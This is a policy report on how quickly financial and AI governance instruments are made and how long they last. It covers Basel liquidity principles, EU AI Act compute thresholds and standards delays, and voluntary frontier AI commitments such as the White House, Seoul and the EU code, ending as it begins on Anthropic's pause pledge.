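The Principles for Sound Liquidity Risk Management and Supervision date from September 2008, the month Lehman Brothers failed. They stayed in place through the crisis, the reforms that followed it and the pandemic. In May 2026 the Basel Committee agreed to consider whether they need "targeted updates", because regulation, supervision and banking have changed so much. By comparison, the committee softened the liquidity coverage ratio barely two years after adopting it.

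However, the committee adopted that ratio because it thought the principles were not enough. Regulators could then argue about withdrawal rates and eligible assets without revisiting the principles. Even after the run on Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023, more than three years passed before the committee agreed to consider an update. The principles' age alone doesn't show whether they lasted because they were sound or because nothing that happened to a bank could clearly contradict them.

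### What happened at Northern Rock

Britain made the most ambitious attempt to supervise finance by principle. Its regulator at the time, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), had eleven Principles for Business, which required firms to act with integrity, take reasonable care and treat customers fairly. *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* (Black, 2008) lists four reasons the FSA gave for relying more heavily on principles. The FSA argued that detailed rules had failed to prevent misconduct and that principles would adapt better to a fast-changing market. It also expected senior managers and small firms to understand principles more easily, and firms to pay more attention to the purpose of a rule and less to its wording. But the FSA never gave up detailed rules, and its handbook still ran to several thousand pages.

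In September 2007, customers queued outside branches of Northern Rock, a British mortgage bank, to withdraw their savings. The bank had funded long-term mortgages largely by borrowing from the financial markets, and when those markets froze, it had to ask the Bank of England for emergency support. A parliamentary committee, quoted by Black, found a "substantial failure of regulation" and said the FSA had "systematically failed in its duty" over Northern Rock.

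The committee mainly criticized the FSA's risk-based supervision, in which a regulator concentrates on the firms it considers most dangerous. Northern Rock therefore shows how much a principle depends on supervision, but doesn't prove that principles are worse than rules. A duty to hold adequate liquidity offers little protection if the supervisor accepts the bank's assurances or rarely visits it. A required ratio would at least have given outsiders a figure to check.

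Detailed rules did not protect Northern Rock either. Less than three months before the run, the FSA had allowed it to use the advanced approach of Basel II, which lowered the capital it had to hold against its mortgages. Black (2010) writes in *The rise, fall and fate of principles based regulation* that the crisis badly damaged the reputation of principles, but that detailed rules "did not fare much better".

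Black's 2008 paper identifies seven paradoxes of regulation by principle, several of which explain why it often disappoints. Principles give firms freedom to innovate, but a firm that can't predict what the regulator will punish may copy other firms. Regulators gain flexibility but may become cautious if politicians won't support tough enforcement. Firms need strong internal controls to turn a principle into daily practice, but Black reports that these controls were among the least developed parts of financial institutions. Above all, principles can build trust between a regulator and a firm, but they work only if some trust already exists.

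Vague international standards also let a government claim to comply without changing anything. RCAP assessors could grade the EU's capital rules "materially non-compliant" in 2014 because they had a detailed text to compare the rules with. If Basel had asked only for adequate capital, the EU could have replied that its banks' capital was adequate, and the assessors would have had little basis for disputing it.

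Black recommends putting detailed rules under a broad principle, so that firms have certainty where they need it and regulators can use the principle against firms that exploit gaps in the rules. The Basel Committee's work on liquidity is organized roughly this way. In such a system, the principle can last for decades while regulators keep amending the rules.

### The OECD AI Principles

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy countries, adopted its AI Principles in May 2019. Under these principles, AI should respect human rights and be transparent, robust, secure and safe, and the people who develop and use it should be accountable. When they were adopted, the public had never used a chatbot like ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022.

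The most precise part of the OECD's AI principles, the definition of an AI system, was the first to go out of date. The 2019 wording covered systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions, which did not clearly describe a model that writes essays or draws pictures. In November 2023 members added "content" to the list. In May 2024, five years after adoption, they revised the principles. They kept all the original ones and added, among other things, that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that threatens to cause undue harm.

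This is a good record for a text about a fast-moving technology. But the Principles are not binding, and a country with no laws on AI could endorse them without passing any. The OECD definition has probably had more practical effect than the broad wording around it, because the EU used a very similar one in its AI Act, where it helps determine who must comply.

### Thresholds for training compute

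Training compute is the total number of calculations that computers carry out to train a model, measured in floating-point operations. Lawmakers use it to decide which models need extra scrutiny, since a developer can estimate it before training ends and larger training runs have generally produced more capable models. A common estimate is:

Training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

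Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, an article in a German digital magazine, cites the same figure from the Austrian regulator RTR.

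Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which classifies it as a model with systemic risk. Its developer must then test it, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a reporting threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. The amount of computation used to train Llama 3.1 falls between the two thresholds.

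The American threshold had little time to become outdated, because President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. California used the same number in its law on frontier AI later that year. The European threshold remains in force, and it shows how a number can be wrong in either direction.

First, developers spend more on training every year, so a threshold meant for a few leading models gradually covers ordinary ones. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 operations within months. Second, developers learn to get the same ability from less computing power, so a dangerous model can fall below the threshold. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, an ability that once took 10^25 operations would take only 1.25 × 10^24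 after three years, and the presumption would not apply to a model trained at that level. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) names two other techniques that undermine the measure: distillation, in which a small model learns from the answers of a large one, and reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error.

The two errors call for opposite corrections. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would exempt Llama 3.1 and many similar models from the extra duties, but it would also exempt more efficient and possibly dangerous models. Lowering it would cover those models and many harmless ones. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) point out in *From Principles to Rules* that compute is only a proxy for a model's capabilities, which are only a proxy for risk. They see a threshold as a first filter, after which a proper risk assessment should determine what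 further duties apply.

The AI Act allows for both errors. According to *Recital 111*, the Commission may also designate an individual model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. This adds a principle to the rule. The Commission can also change the threshold through a delegated act, a procedure for updating parts of a law without passing a new one. Parliament and the Council of ministers have three months to object, which they can extend by another three.

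So far, the Commission has been slow to use this power. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported revising the threshold and giving developers a way to contest the classification. The Commission planned to brief member states in September 2025. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reports that an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026 but put off work on the criteria for systemic risk. By April the Commission still had not committed to a change.

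The European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the law as amended up to 27 July 2026, still sets the threshold at 10^25, even after a wider revision of the Act. By then, at least ten months had passed since the planned briefing, long enough for time horizons to grow more than fivefold on the four-month trend. The Act requires the Commission to update the number "when necessary", which is itself a principle, so somebody has to judge when that is. Officials may hesitate because a new number would change the duties of particular companies, some of which are already preparing to comply.

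The Commission can act faster when it doesn't have to change a law. Its guidelines set a second, lower threshold for deciding whether a model counts as general-purpose. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the Commission's working paper of early 2025 proposed 10^22 operations. The final guidelines of July 2025 raised the number to 10^23. The Commission expects to revise the guidelines as the technology develops. But they only explain how the Commission interprets the law, so a court could disagree with them.

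### Starting with principles and adding rules

Schuett and colleagues propose that governments start with broad duties for frontier AI developers, such as reducing risks to an acceptable level, and make the law more detailed as good practice emerges. In the meantime, regulators and independent testers would watch developers closely. Before releasing a model, a developer might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model is safe enough. Some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices.

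They apply the idea to nine safety practices, and the right level of detail varies among them. Regulators can already write specific rules about what a developer must report, but they should leave the methods for preventing misuse open because these change too quickly. For several years developers relied mainly on human ratings of a model's answers to teach it to refuse harmful requests. By 2024, research suggested that it might work better to change how the model represents harmful behaviour internally. A rule that required the older method could have held back the newer one. In Kaplow's terms, reporting comes up often enough to justify the work of writing a rule, while misuse prevention does not yet. The EU has similarly put broad duties in the AI Act and more detail in a code of practice.

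Two of the proposal's seven stated assumptions are in tension. Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators have limited expertise and limited access to information, but also that they are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. Both may be true, since it is often easier to find faults in a plan than to write one. But at Northern Rock, an experienced regulator supervising a familiar kind of business missed the bank's most obvious weakness. An AI regulator with a small staff would have to judge companies' safety cases for models that nobody has seen before, and Schuett and colleagues assume that those companies' interests differ from the public's. They therefore call for governments to build up expertise urgently. Without that expertise, regulation based on principles would be vague and provide little protection.

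Moving from principles to rules later on would be harder for an international body than for a national regulator. Members could probably agree on a broad duty within months. Each country would then interpret it differently, and its companies would build their procedures around that interpretation. By the time practice had settled enough for a common rule, members might be defending several national versions, as the Basel Committee's members were when they first tried to agree on a common measure of capital. Members could reduce this problem by agreeing early on the parts that are already specific, especially what developers must report and to whom. Regulators in different countries would then at least be judging the same information.

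## How long do formal technical standards for AI take?

Formal technical standards for AI have so far taken about three years or longer. The European Commission requested a set of them for the EU's AI Act in May 2023. Companies could first rely on one in October 2026, 41 months later, while the rest were still in development. The delay was one reason the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems by 12 to 16 months. Very little of this work deals with frontier AI.

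A technical standard is an agreed description of how to make, test or manage something, such as a plug, a medical device or a company's use of AI. Companies can usually choose whether to follow it. Bank regulators agree on a standard first and then wait for national laws, whereas the EU passed its AI law first and left much of the detail to standards that did not yet exist.

### How ISO and IEC make a standard

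Most international AI standards come from a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The members of both organisations are national standards bodies, such as the British Standards Institution. Each national body brings together companies, researchers, officials and interest groups in a "mirror committee", which decides how the country votes and sends experts to the international working groups.

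A draft goes through numbered stages:

| Stage | What happens | Usual length |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Proposal | National bodies vote on whether to start the project and offer experts | 2–3 months |
| 20 Preparation | A working group writes the first draft | Several months to more than a year |
| 30 Committee | National bodies comment, sometimes in several rounds | 2–4 months per round |
| 40 Enquiry | National bodies vote and comment on a nearly finished text | About 5 months, including translation |
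| 50 Approval | National bodies vote yes or no on the final text | 2 months |
| 60 Publication | ISO and IEC issue the standard | A few weeks |

Committees set a target of 18, 24 or 36 months for the whole project. The voting and comment periods alone take about a year, partly because of translation, even if every vote succeeds at the first attempt. The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce, reports that ISO registered a draft on AI logging on 17 September 2025, but the three-month vote was not due to open until 18 November.

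At the enquiry stage, a draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating countries support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against it. If 36 participating countries vote and no one else does, the draft can pass with nine votes against it. ISO and IEC call their standards consensus standards, by which they mean general agreement without sustained opposition from an important group. On the Basel Committee, one objecting country could have held up the text.

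### ISO/IEC 42001

The best-known result of this process is ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation. The joint committee took up the project in about 2020, put a full draft to enquiry in 2022 and published the standard in December 2023. This took roughly three years, close to the longest official target.

An organisation that follows ISO/IEC 42001 adopts a policy on AI, decides who is responsible for what, assesses the risks and effects of its systems, and regularly checks and corrects its own procedures. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation must justify leaving any out. It can then hire an outside auditor to certify that it meets the standard.

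OpenAI released ChatGPT while the draft of ISO/IEC 42001 was in its final stages. This did not make the standard obsolete, because it does not require models to reach a particular score or companies to use a particular technology. For the same reason, a certificate proves little about any particular model. A hospital that buys a scheduling tool and a company that trains frontier models can both hold one.

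The standard's supporting documents took longer. Requirements for the auditors who certify companies came only in 2025, and a guide to applying the standard was still being prepared that November. The committee's basic vocabulary of AI dates from 2022. In November 2025, ETUC's newsletter listed amendments to cover AI agents as a future project, although developers were already selling agents to the public.

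### The standards that the EU requested

In Europe, the European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) and its electrotechnical counterpart, CENELEC, do most of this work. Their members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries (Euronews, 2025). The stages resemble those at ISO, with a public enquiry that normally lasts 12 weeks and a formal vote that lasts eight. Once they adopt a standard, every member must publish it unchanged as a national standard. Transposition is therefore close to automatic, whereas it can take years for a Basel standard.

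Some European standards, called harmonised standards, also have a special role in EU law. Once the Commission cites one in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that companies that follow it comply with the matching part of the law. For example, Article 17 of the AI Act requires a company that sells software for screening job applications to have a quality management system. If the company follows the cited standard for these systems, authorities presume that its system complies. Otherwise, the company has to prove compliance in some other way.

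The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects, all related to high-risk AI systems. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity among them. High-risk systems include those used in hiring, credit scoring and policing, as well as safety components in products such as lifts and medical devices.

| Step | Date | Months after the request |
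|---|---|---|
| Commission requests the standards | May 2023 | 0 |
| First deadline | April 2025 | 23 |
| Second deadline | August 2025 | 27 |
| Exceptional measures to speed up the work | October 2025 | 29 |
| CEN and CENELEC adopt the first standard | July 2026 | 38 |
| Commission cites it in the Official Journal | October 2026 | 41 |

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) records that CEN and CENELEC missed both deadlines. The second, which the Commission set in June 2025 for that August, was never realistic. The two bodies had already told Euronews in April that the work would continue into 2026.

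The first deadline had its own problems. Experts started drafting before the law was final, and the AI Act appeared in the Official Journal only in July 2024, 14 months into a 23-month schedule. They could not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001 either, because it mainly helps an organisation manage its own AI well, whereas the Act is meant to protect other people's health, safety and rights. The committee responsible, JTC 21, was also large. More than 300 experts from 24 countries took part in its May 2025 meeting, with over 1,000 more in national mirror committees, according to CADE's *European experts convene in Stavanger to harmonise AI standards* (2025). Many of the experts had never written a standard.

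### The exceptional measures of October 2025

To free up JTC 21's schedule, the boards that oversee CEN and CENELEC's technical work decided on 30 September 2025 that the committee could not start new projects unrelated to the Commission's request until the public enquiry on the requested standards was complete. In mid-October they also changed the procedure for developing the standards (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025).

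Under one change, a small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts, which the full working groups would then receive "for information and final comments". Under the other, if a draft passed the public enquiry, CEN and CENELEC could publish it without a formal vote and leave the comments they had received for the next version. Skipping the vote saves eight weeks, and putting off the comments could save more, since experts may need months to agree on a reply to each one.

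ISO also lets a committee skip its final vote, but only if the text needs no technical changes after the enquiry. The European measure went further, because it allowed CEN and CENELEC to publish a draft without correcting a real fault that an expert had pointed out.

The two bodies called the measures exceptional and temporary, and stressed that the enquiry would remain open to all national members and interest groups. Some experts in the working groups still raised concerns, and MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025) reported that several key people in the work opposed the departure from the usual consensus process. Their opposition is understandable, because people who had spent years negotiating a text would see a few colleagues finish it, and a union or consumer group that objected in the enquiry might have to wait years for an answer.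 The committee's chair responded with a plan for applying the measures that took the experts' concerns into account.

People already had doubts about who influenced these standards. In the summer of 2025, the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry into how the Commission ensures that the process is transparent and inclusive. The organisation that complained had written a report on the subject and had questioned the Commission about the mix of experts on JTC 21 and the transparency rules that apply to CEN and CENELEC, European Ombudsman documents show. In November 2026, the inquiry led to a request for more transparency, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

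### One finished standard

By early December 2026, the Commission had cited one standard under the AI Act, EN 18286, on quality management systems. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July, and it became usable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) notes that companies following it are presumed to comply with Article 17 only. The company with the hiring software still has no harmonised standard for managing risks, checking its data or measuring accuracy.

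EN 18286 is weak evidence that the exceptional measures worked. Its working group agreed on the draft unanimously on 14 October 2025, the first day of the meeting at which the boards adopted the measures, so the draft probably did not need the small drafting group. The standard was adopted almost six months after the public enquiry closed on 22 January 2026, which is a long time for a procedure meant to allow direct publication.

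The other drafts were further behind. In November 2025, CEN-CENELEC expected the enquiry on risk management to follow soon (*The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*). The draft went out for enquiry in May 2026, according to the cover of CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026). By July, a draft on trustworthiness that originally covered logging, transparency and human oversight had only logging in its title (CEN-CENELEC, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026, Slovenian edition). Splitting a subject this way can get part of it finished sooner, but the rest then needs its own standard.

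EN 18286 took about eleven and a half months from the start of its enquiry to its citation. If the risk management standard moves at the same pace, companies could rely on it from about April or May 2027. CEN and CENELEC had aimed to make the delayed standards available by the end of 2026.

### How late standards changed the law

The AI Act's duties for most high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them as part of a package of changes to digital law. Parliament approved the AI part, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 16 June 2026, and the member governments approved it on 29 June (Council of the EU, 2026). It took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

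The European Union's duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. The date for AI in regulated products was postponed by a year, to 2 August 2028. The preamble of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) attributes the postponement to late standards and to delays in setting up national authorities and arrangements for checking whether systems comply.

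Supporters of the postponement could argue that the old date was impossible to meet. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026) calls it unrealistic for many businesses because they had neither standards nor final guidance. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and without a standard each company would have had to decide what that meant. A large company can pay lawyers and engineers to work it out, but a small one may guess or withdraw its product. The missing authorities strengthen the argument, because some systems need an outside assessment and there might have been nobody to carry it out.

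On the other hand, the Act's duties did not depend on harmonised standards, which are voluntary. A company could have tested its hiring software for bias and documented the results without one. During the delay, job applicants rejected by such software lack the Act's protection. The Mondaq article notes that food inspectors can visit a sandwich chain's kitchens unannounced, but no equivalent regime covers the software the chain uses to screen job applicants.

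The delay may also have lasting effects. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), systems already in service before the new dates fall under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A company that starts using a hiring system in November 2027 could therefore avoid the rules for as long as it doesn't significantly change the design.

Critics can also point to a conflict of interest, because companies supply many of the experts who write the standards, and some of those companies benefit when the law applies later. The Commission's original proposal would have made this worse by tying the start of the duties to the availability of standards or other support. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead, but they have now moved one once, so companies may expect them to do it again.

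So little was ready by the summer of 2026 that there was probably no good alternative to some delay. The more avoidable mistake was the Commission's decision in 2023 to allow 23 months for standards on a new subject. The Commission itself estimates that a European standard takes six years on average, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*. Basel II took just as long, counted from the start of its review.

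In October 2026 the Commission proposed to cut the average to four years. The proposal would set clearer deadlines, accept interim results as support for compliance and clarify when the Commission may issue "common specifications", technical rules that can stand in for a missing standard. Eunews' *Technical standards for businesses* (2026) adds that the Commission could give some requests to organisations other than the three recognised European standards bodies. Parliament and the Council still have to approve the proposal. The Digital Omnibus adds to the workload by asking the Commission to request further standards for products that fall under both the AI Act and older safety laws. These standards are supposed to build on AI Act standards that mostly do not exist yet.

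### Do these standards reach frontier AI?

Between the Commission's request and the adoption of EN 18286, the time horizon of the best models grew from minutes to many hours. The standard is still usable because it deals with how a company organises its work. It also wasn't written specifically for frontier models.

The AI Act treats general-purpose models separately from high-risk systems. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's research service. The Commission refers developers to a voluntary Code of Practice, but following it does not give them the presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard would. The standards for high-risk systems can apply indirectly to a frontier model built into a product such as hiring software. They would then cover accuracy or human oversight in hiring, but not the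 possibility that the same model could help someone attack a computer network.

Several frontier developers have published safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards they will use if a model has them. Some researchers are trying to connect these frameworks with established methods of risk management. Siméon Campos and colleagues argue in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) that developers should first decide how much risk is acceptable, as other dangerous industries do. Developers would then translate that level into pairs of measurable limits. For example, if a model reached a certain score on a test of hacking ability, its safeguards would have to block a certain share of attempts at misuse.

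The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) looks at who inside a company should answer for such decisions. The code requires developers to assign four responsibilities: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing independent assurance. The report uses practice in other safety-critical industries to interpret these duties and turns them into a checklist. Banks have long divided responsibility similarly. The managers who run a business are responsible for its risks, a separate department monitors those risks, internal auditors check both groups, and the board oversees all three. A frontier developer could copy this structure much sooner than experts could agree on how to measure the risks.

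Formal work on testing has started, but it covers only part of what frontier models do. In November 2025, ISO and IEC had two general documents on testing AI close to publication and were drafting two more specific ones. The first of these drafts is on red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The second is on assessing the quality of systems that answer written prompts with text. Judging by its title, the second would not cover agents that run programs and work on a task for hours, where the largest recent gains and several of the 2026 incidents occurred. The joint committee was also preparing a framework for reporting AI incidents.

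Tests for frontier models go out of date quickly, so a formal standard should probably cover how testers work and report rather than name particular tests. It could specify how many attempts testers give a model, which tools the model may use and how testers estimate uncertainty. Regulators could then compare results from different laboratories even after the tests had changed.

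## How fast were the AI agreements of 2023 to 2025 made, and have they lasted?

Between 2023 and 2025, governments and companies made six well-known agreements on frontier AI, each in ten months or less. Nobody had formally cancelled any of them by December 2026, but the companies that made promises to the White House in 2023 had public evidence of keeping only about half of those promises. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The EU's code of practice has the best chance of lasting, because it helps companies comply with a law that the European Commission can enforce.

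All six are fast-track instruments, meaning commitments, codes or declarations that the parties agree on within months, outside the usual process for treaties, laws or technical standards. The table also includes the reporting scheme for one of them and, for comparison, the Council of Europe's AI convention.

| Instrument | Start | Agreement | Time | Who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House voluntary commitments | May 2023 | July 2023 | 11 weeks | 7 companies, later 16 |
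| G7 Hiroshima code of conduct | May 2023 | October 2023 | 5 months | 7 countries and the EU |
| OECD reporting framework for the Hiroshima code | October 2023 | February 2025 | 15 months | Open to any developer |
| Bletchley Declaration | June 2023 | November 2023 | 5 months | 28 countries and the EU |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | November 2023 | May 2024 | 6 months | 16 companies, later 20 |
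| International network of AI safety institutes | May 2024 | November 2024 | 6 months | 9 countries and the EU |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | September 2024 | July 2025 | 9 months | More than two dozen companies |
| Council of Europe AI convention | 2019 | May 2024 | 5 years | 20 countries and the EU have signed |

Two of the start dates are approximate. The White House row starts from a meeting with the heads of four AI companies on 4 May 2023, and the Seoul row starts from the previous summit in the series, at Bletchley.

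The EU code was the slowest of the six, and it missed its legal deadline of 2 May 2025 by ten weeks. It was still quick for a text with about 1,000 participants. Thirteen independent experts wrote it and took comments on successive drafts, so they did not need every participant's consent.

### What the signatories promised

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first White House commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies made eight commitments, including to let testers attack their models before release, share information about risks, and protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. They also promised to reward outsiders who report flaws and to label AI-generated sound and images. The White House set up no way to monitor whether the companies kept these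 promises (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*).

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were more demanding. Each company promised to assess the risks of its frontier models, set thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable, and explain what it would do if a model reached them. In the extreme case, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Companies were to publish a safety framework covering these points before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts twenty signatories, including the Chinese developers Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.ai. The commitments mention reviews of how a company holds itself accountable, but no outside body checks the results.

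The G7's Hiroshima code lists eleven actions for developers of advanced AI, such as testing models throughout development, publicly reporting the models' limits and investing in security. The G7 had no way to check whether developers followed the code until February 2025, when the OECD opened a reporting framework. Companies answer a questionnaire about how they apply the code, and the OECD publishes the answers without verifying them. The questionnaire took three times as long to produce as the code. Twenty organisations had taken part by the summer of 2025.

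The governments that signed the Bletchley Declaration agreed only that frontier AI could cause serious harm, through loss of control or deliberate misuse, and promised to cooperate on research and keep meeting. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), which was meant to do some of the technical work, set out in its founding statement to help governments understand the risks of advanced AI and to suggest solutions. Neither agreement includes a way to check compliance.

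The EU Code of Practice has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models. A developer that signs this chapter must write a safety framework, give it to the Commission's AI Office, test its models for severe risks and report serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

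### Four tests of durability

An agreement can last in several senses, and a text can survive on a website long after everyone has stopped following it. Four tests separate these senses:

- The text still stands.
- The body behind it still exists.
- The signatories still do what they promised.
- The content still fits current models.

| Instrument | Text | Body | Promises | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
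| White House commitments | Stands | Never had one | About half kept, on public evidence | Fits partly |
| Hiroshima code | Stands | OECD collects reports | Hard to verify | Fits mostly |
| Bletchley Declaration | Stands | Summits continue | Mostly kept, but modest | Fits mostly |
| Seoul commitments | Stands | Never had one | 12 of 20 companies published a framework | Fits mostly |
| Network of institutes | Narrower mission | Exists under a new name | Kept within the narrower mission | Fits |
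| EU Code of Practice | Stands | AI Office | Commission is asking questions | Fits |

### The texts outlived a binding order

President Biden's executive order had more force than any of the voluntary texts because it required developers to report the results of their safety tests to the government, but President Trump revoked it on his first day in office. The White House commitments covered some of the same subjects but had no legal force, and Wang and colleagues note that nobody undid them.

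The weaker text probably survived because it was so easy to keep. Companies have a reason to lobby against an order that burdens them, and a new president can cancel it with a signature. Nobody has much reason to seek the repeal of a promise that carries no penalty. Survival of the text is therefore the easiest test for an agreement to pass and the least informative about whether it works.

The companies that made the White House commitments said they intended to follow them until regulations on the same issues came into force. The EU's AI Act and a 2025 California law now cover some of those issues, so a company could argue that part of its promise has lapsed.

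The Bletchley Declaration is still in place too, but two of its leading signatories, the United States and Britain, have since disagreed with other governments about what should follow. Both refused to sign a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI that about 60 countries signed at the Paris summit in February 2025. JD Vance, the American vice president, warned the summit against excessive regulation. The British government objected that the statement was too vague about global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Neither country withdrew from the Bletchley Declaration, and the summits continued, with one in New Delhi in February 2026. The second edition of the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review commissioned at the Bletchley summit, came out the same month.

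### The institutes lost the word "safety"

Britain created its AI Safety Institute around the time of the Bletchley summit, when the United States also announced its own. In February 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and directed it towards crime and national security and away from subjects such as bias. In June 2025 the Trump administration turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre still tests models for national security risks, but its mission now includes helping American companies and resisting foreign rules that the administration considers burdensome.

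The network also dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025. After a meeting in San Diego, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) places it in a wider trend.

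The network kept all its members when it changed its name. UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025) lists the same nine countries and the EU that had founded it a year earlier. The members have since met in Seoul and published a document on good practice in testing, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*.

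The network dropped part of its original ambition. Its founding statement included suggesting solutions to reduce harm, whereas its new name refers only to measurement. The narrower aim may have helped the network survive, because an American administration hostile to international AI rules can still accept shared methods for testing models. Those methods would also be useful to any later standard that sets limits, but the network now has less of a mandate to say what those limits should be.

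### How many promises have companies kept?

Wang and colleagues tried to answer this for the White House commitments. They split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the original text, and looked for evidence that each of the 16 companies had met them. They used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored all the cases separately and agreed on 76% of them. The whole team settled the rest.

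The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%) and Google (77%). Apple scored lowest, with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off date.

Scores varied even more between promises. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements with the American safety institute. Every company reported what its models could do, which companies advertise anyway. The average for labelling AI-generated sound and images was 92%, partly because half of the companies developed no models that produced either and so met the indicators automatically.

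These figures measure what companies disclosed, which can differ from what they did. Apart from one promise about public reports, the companies had never agreed to publish evidence, and a company may have good reason not to disclose how it protects its model weights. Actual compliance could therefore be higher than 53%.

The study also can't show that the commitments changed the companies' behaviour. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, while the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to act before the cut-off, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices fitted the commitments better. If so, the commitments partly described what the leading companies were already doing.

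The Seoul commitments included one promise that anyone can check, to publish a safety framework. Eight of the twenty signatories had still not published one by November 2025, nine months after the deadline. The eight included all three Chinese signatories, but also five companies from elsewhere.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve existing frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied its rivals' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could have promised much more without devising new practices.

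Many of the promises leave the decision to the company. The frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" about serious steps, including pausing development. Several companies measure a model's risk against what competitors have released, which could lower standards across the industry as each company cites the others' releases to justify its own. None of the twelve companies promised to let outside testers publish their findings without interference. Most did better at describing how they would decide whether to release a model, and ten of the twelve scored at least 50% on this.

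Low scores do not prove that the companies are careless. The study graded documents, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. The benchmark is also demanding, and it comes from a framework whose lead author, Siméon Campos, co-wrote the study. Frontier AI companies have had a few years to develop these methods, compared with decades for the aviation industry.

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that it is often unclear to outsiders whether a company follows its safety framework. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had promised to commission outside reviews of their compliance, but Anthropic's would check only whether it had followed its procedures, not whether its safeguards worked.

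### How Anthropic's pause pledge ended

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards to keep the risk acceptable. If its models became too dangerous for its safeguards, it would have to stop until the safeguards caught up. This was the clearest pledge of its kind, and every signatory of the Seoul commitments agreed to something similar eight months later.

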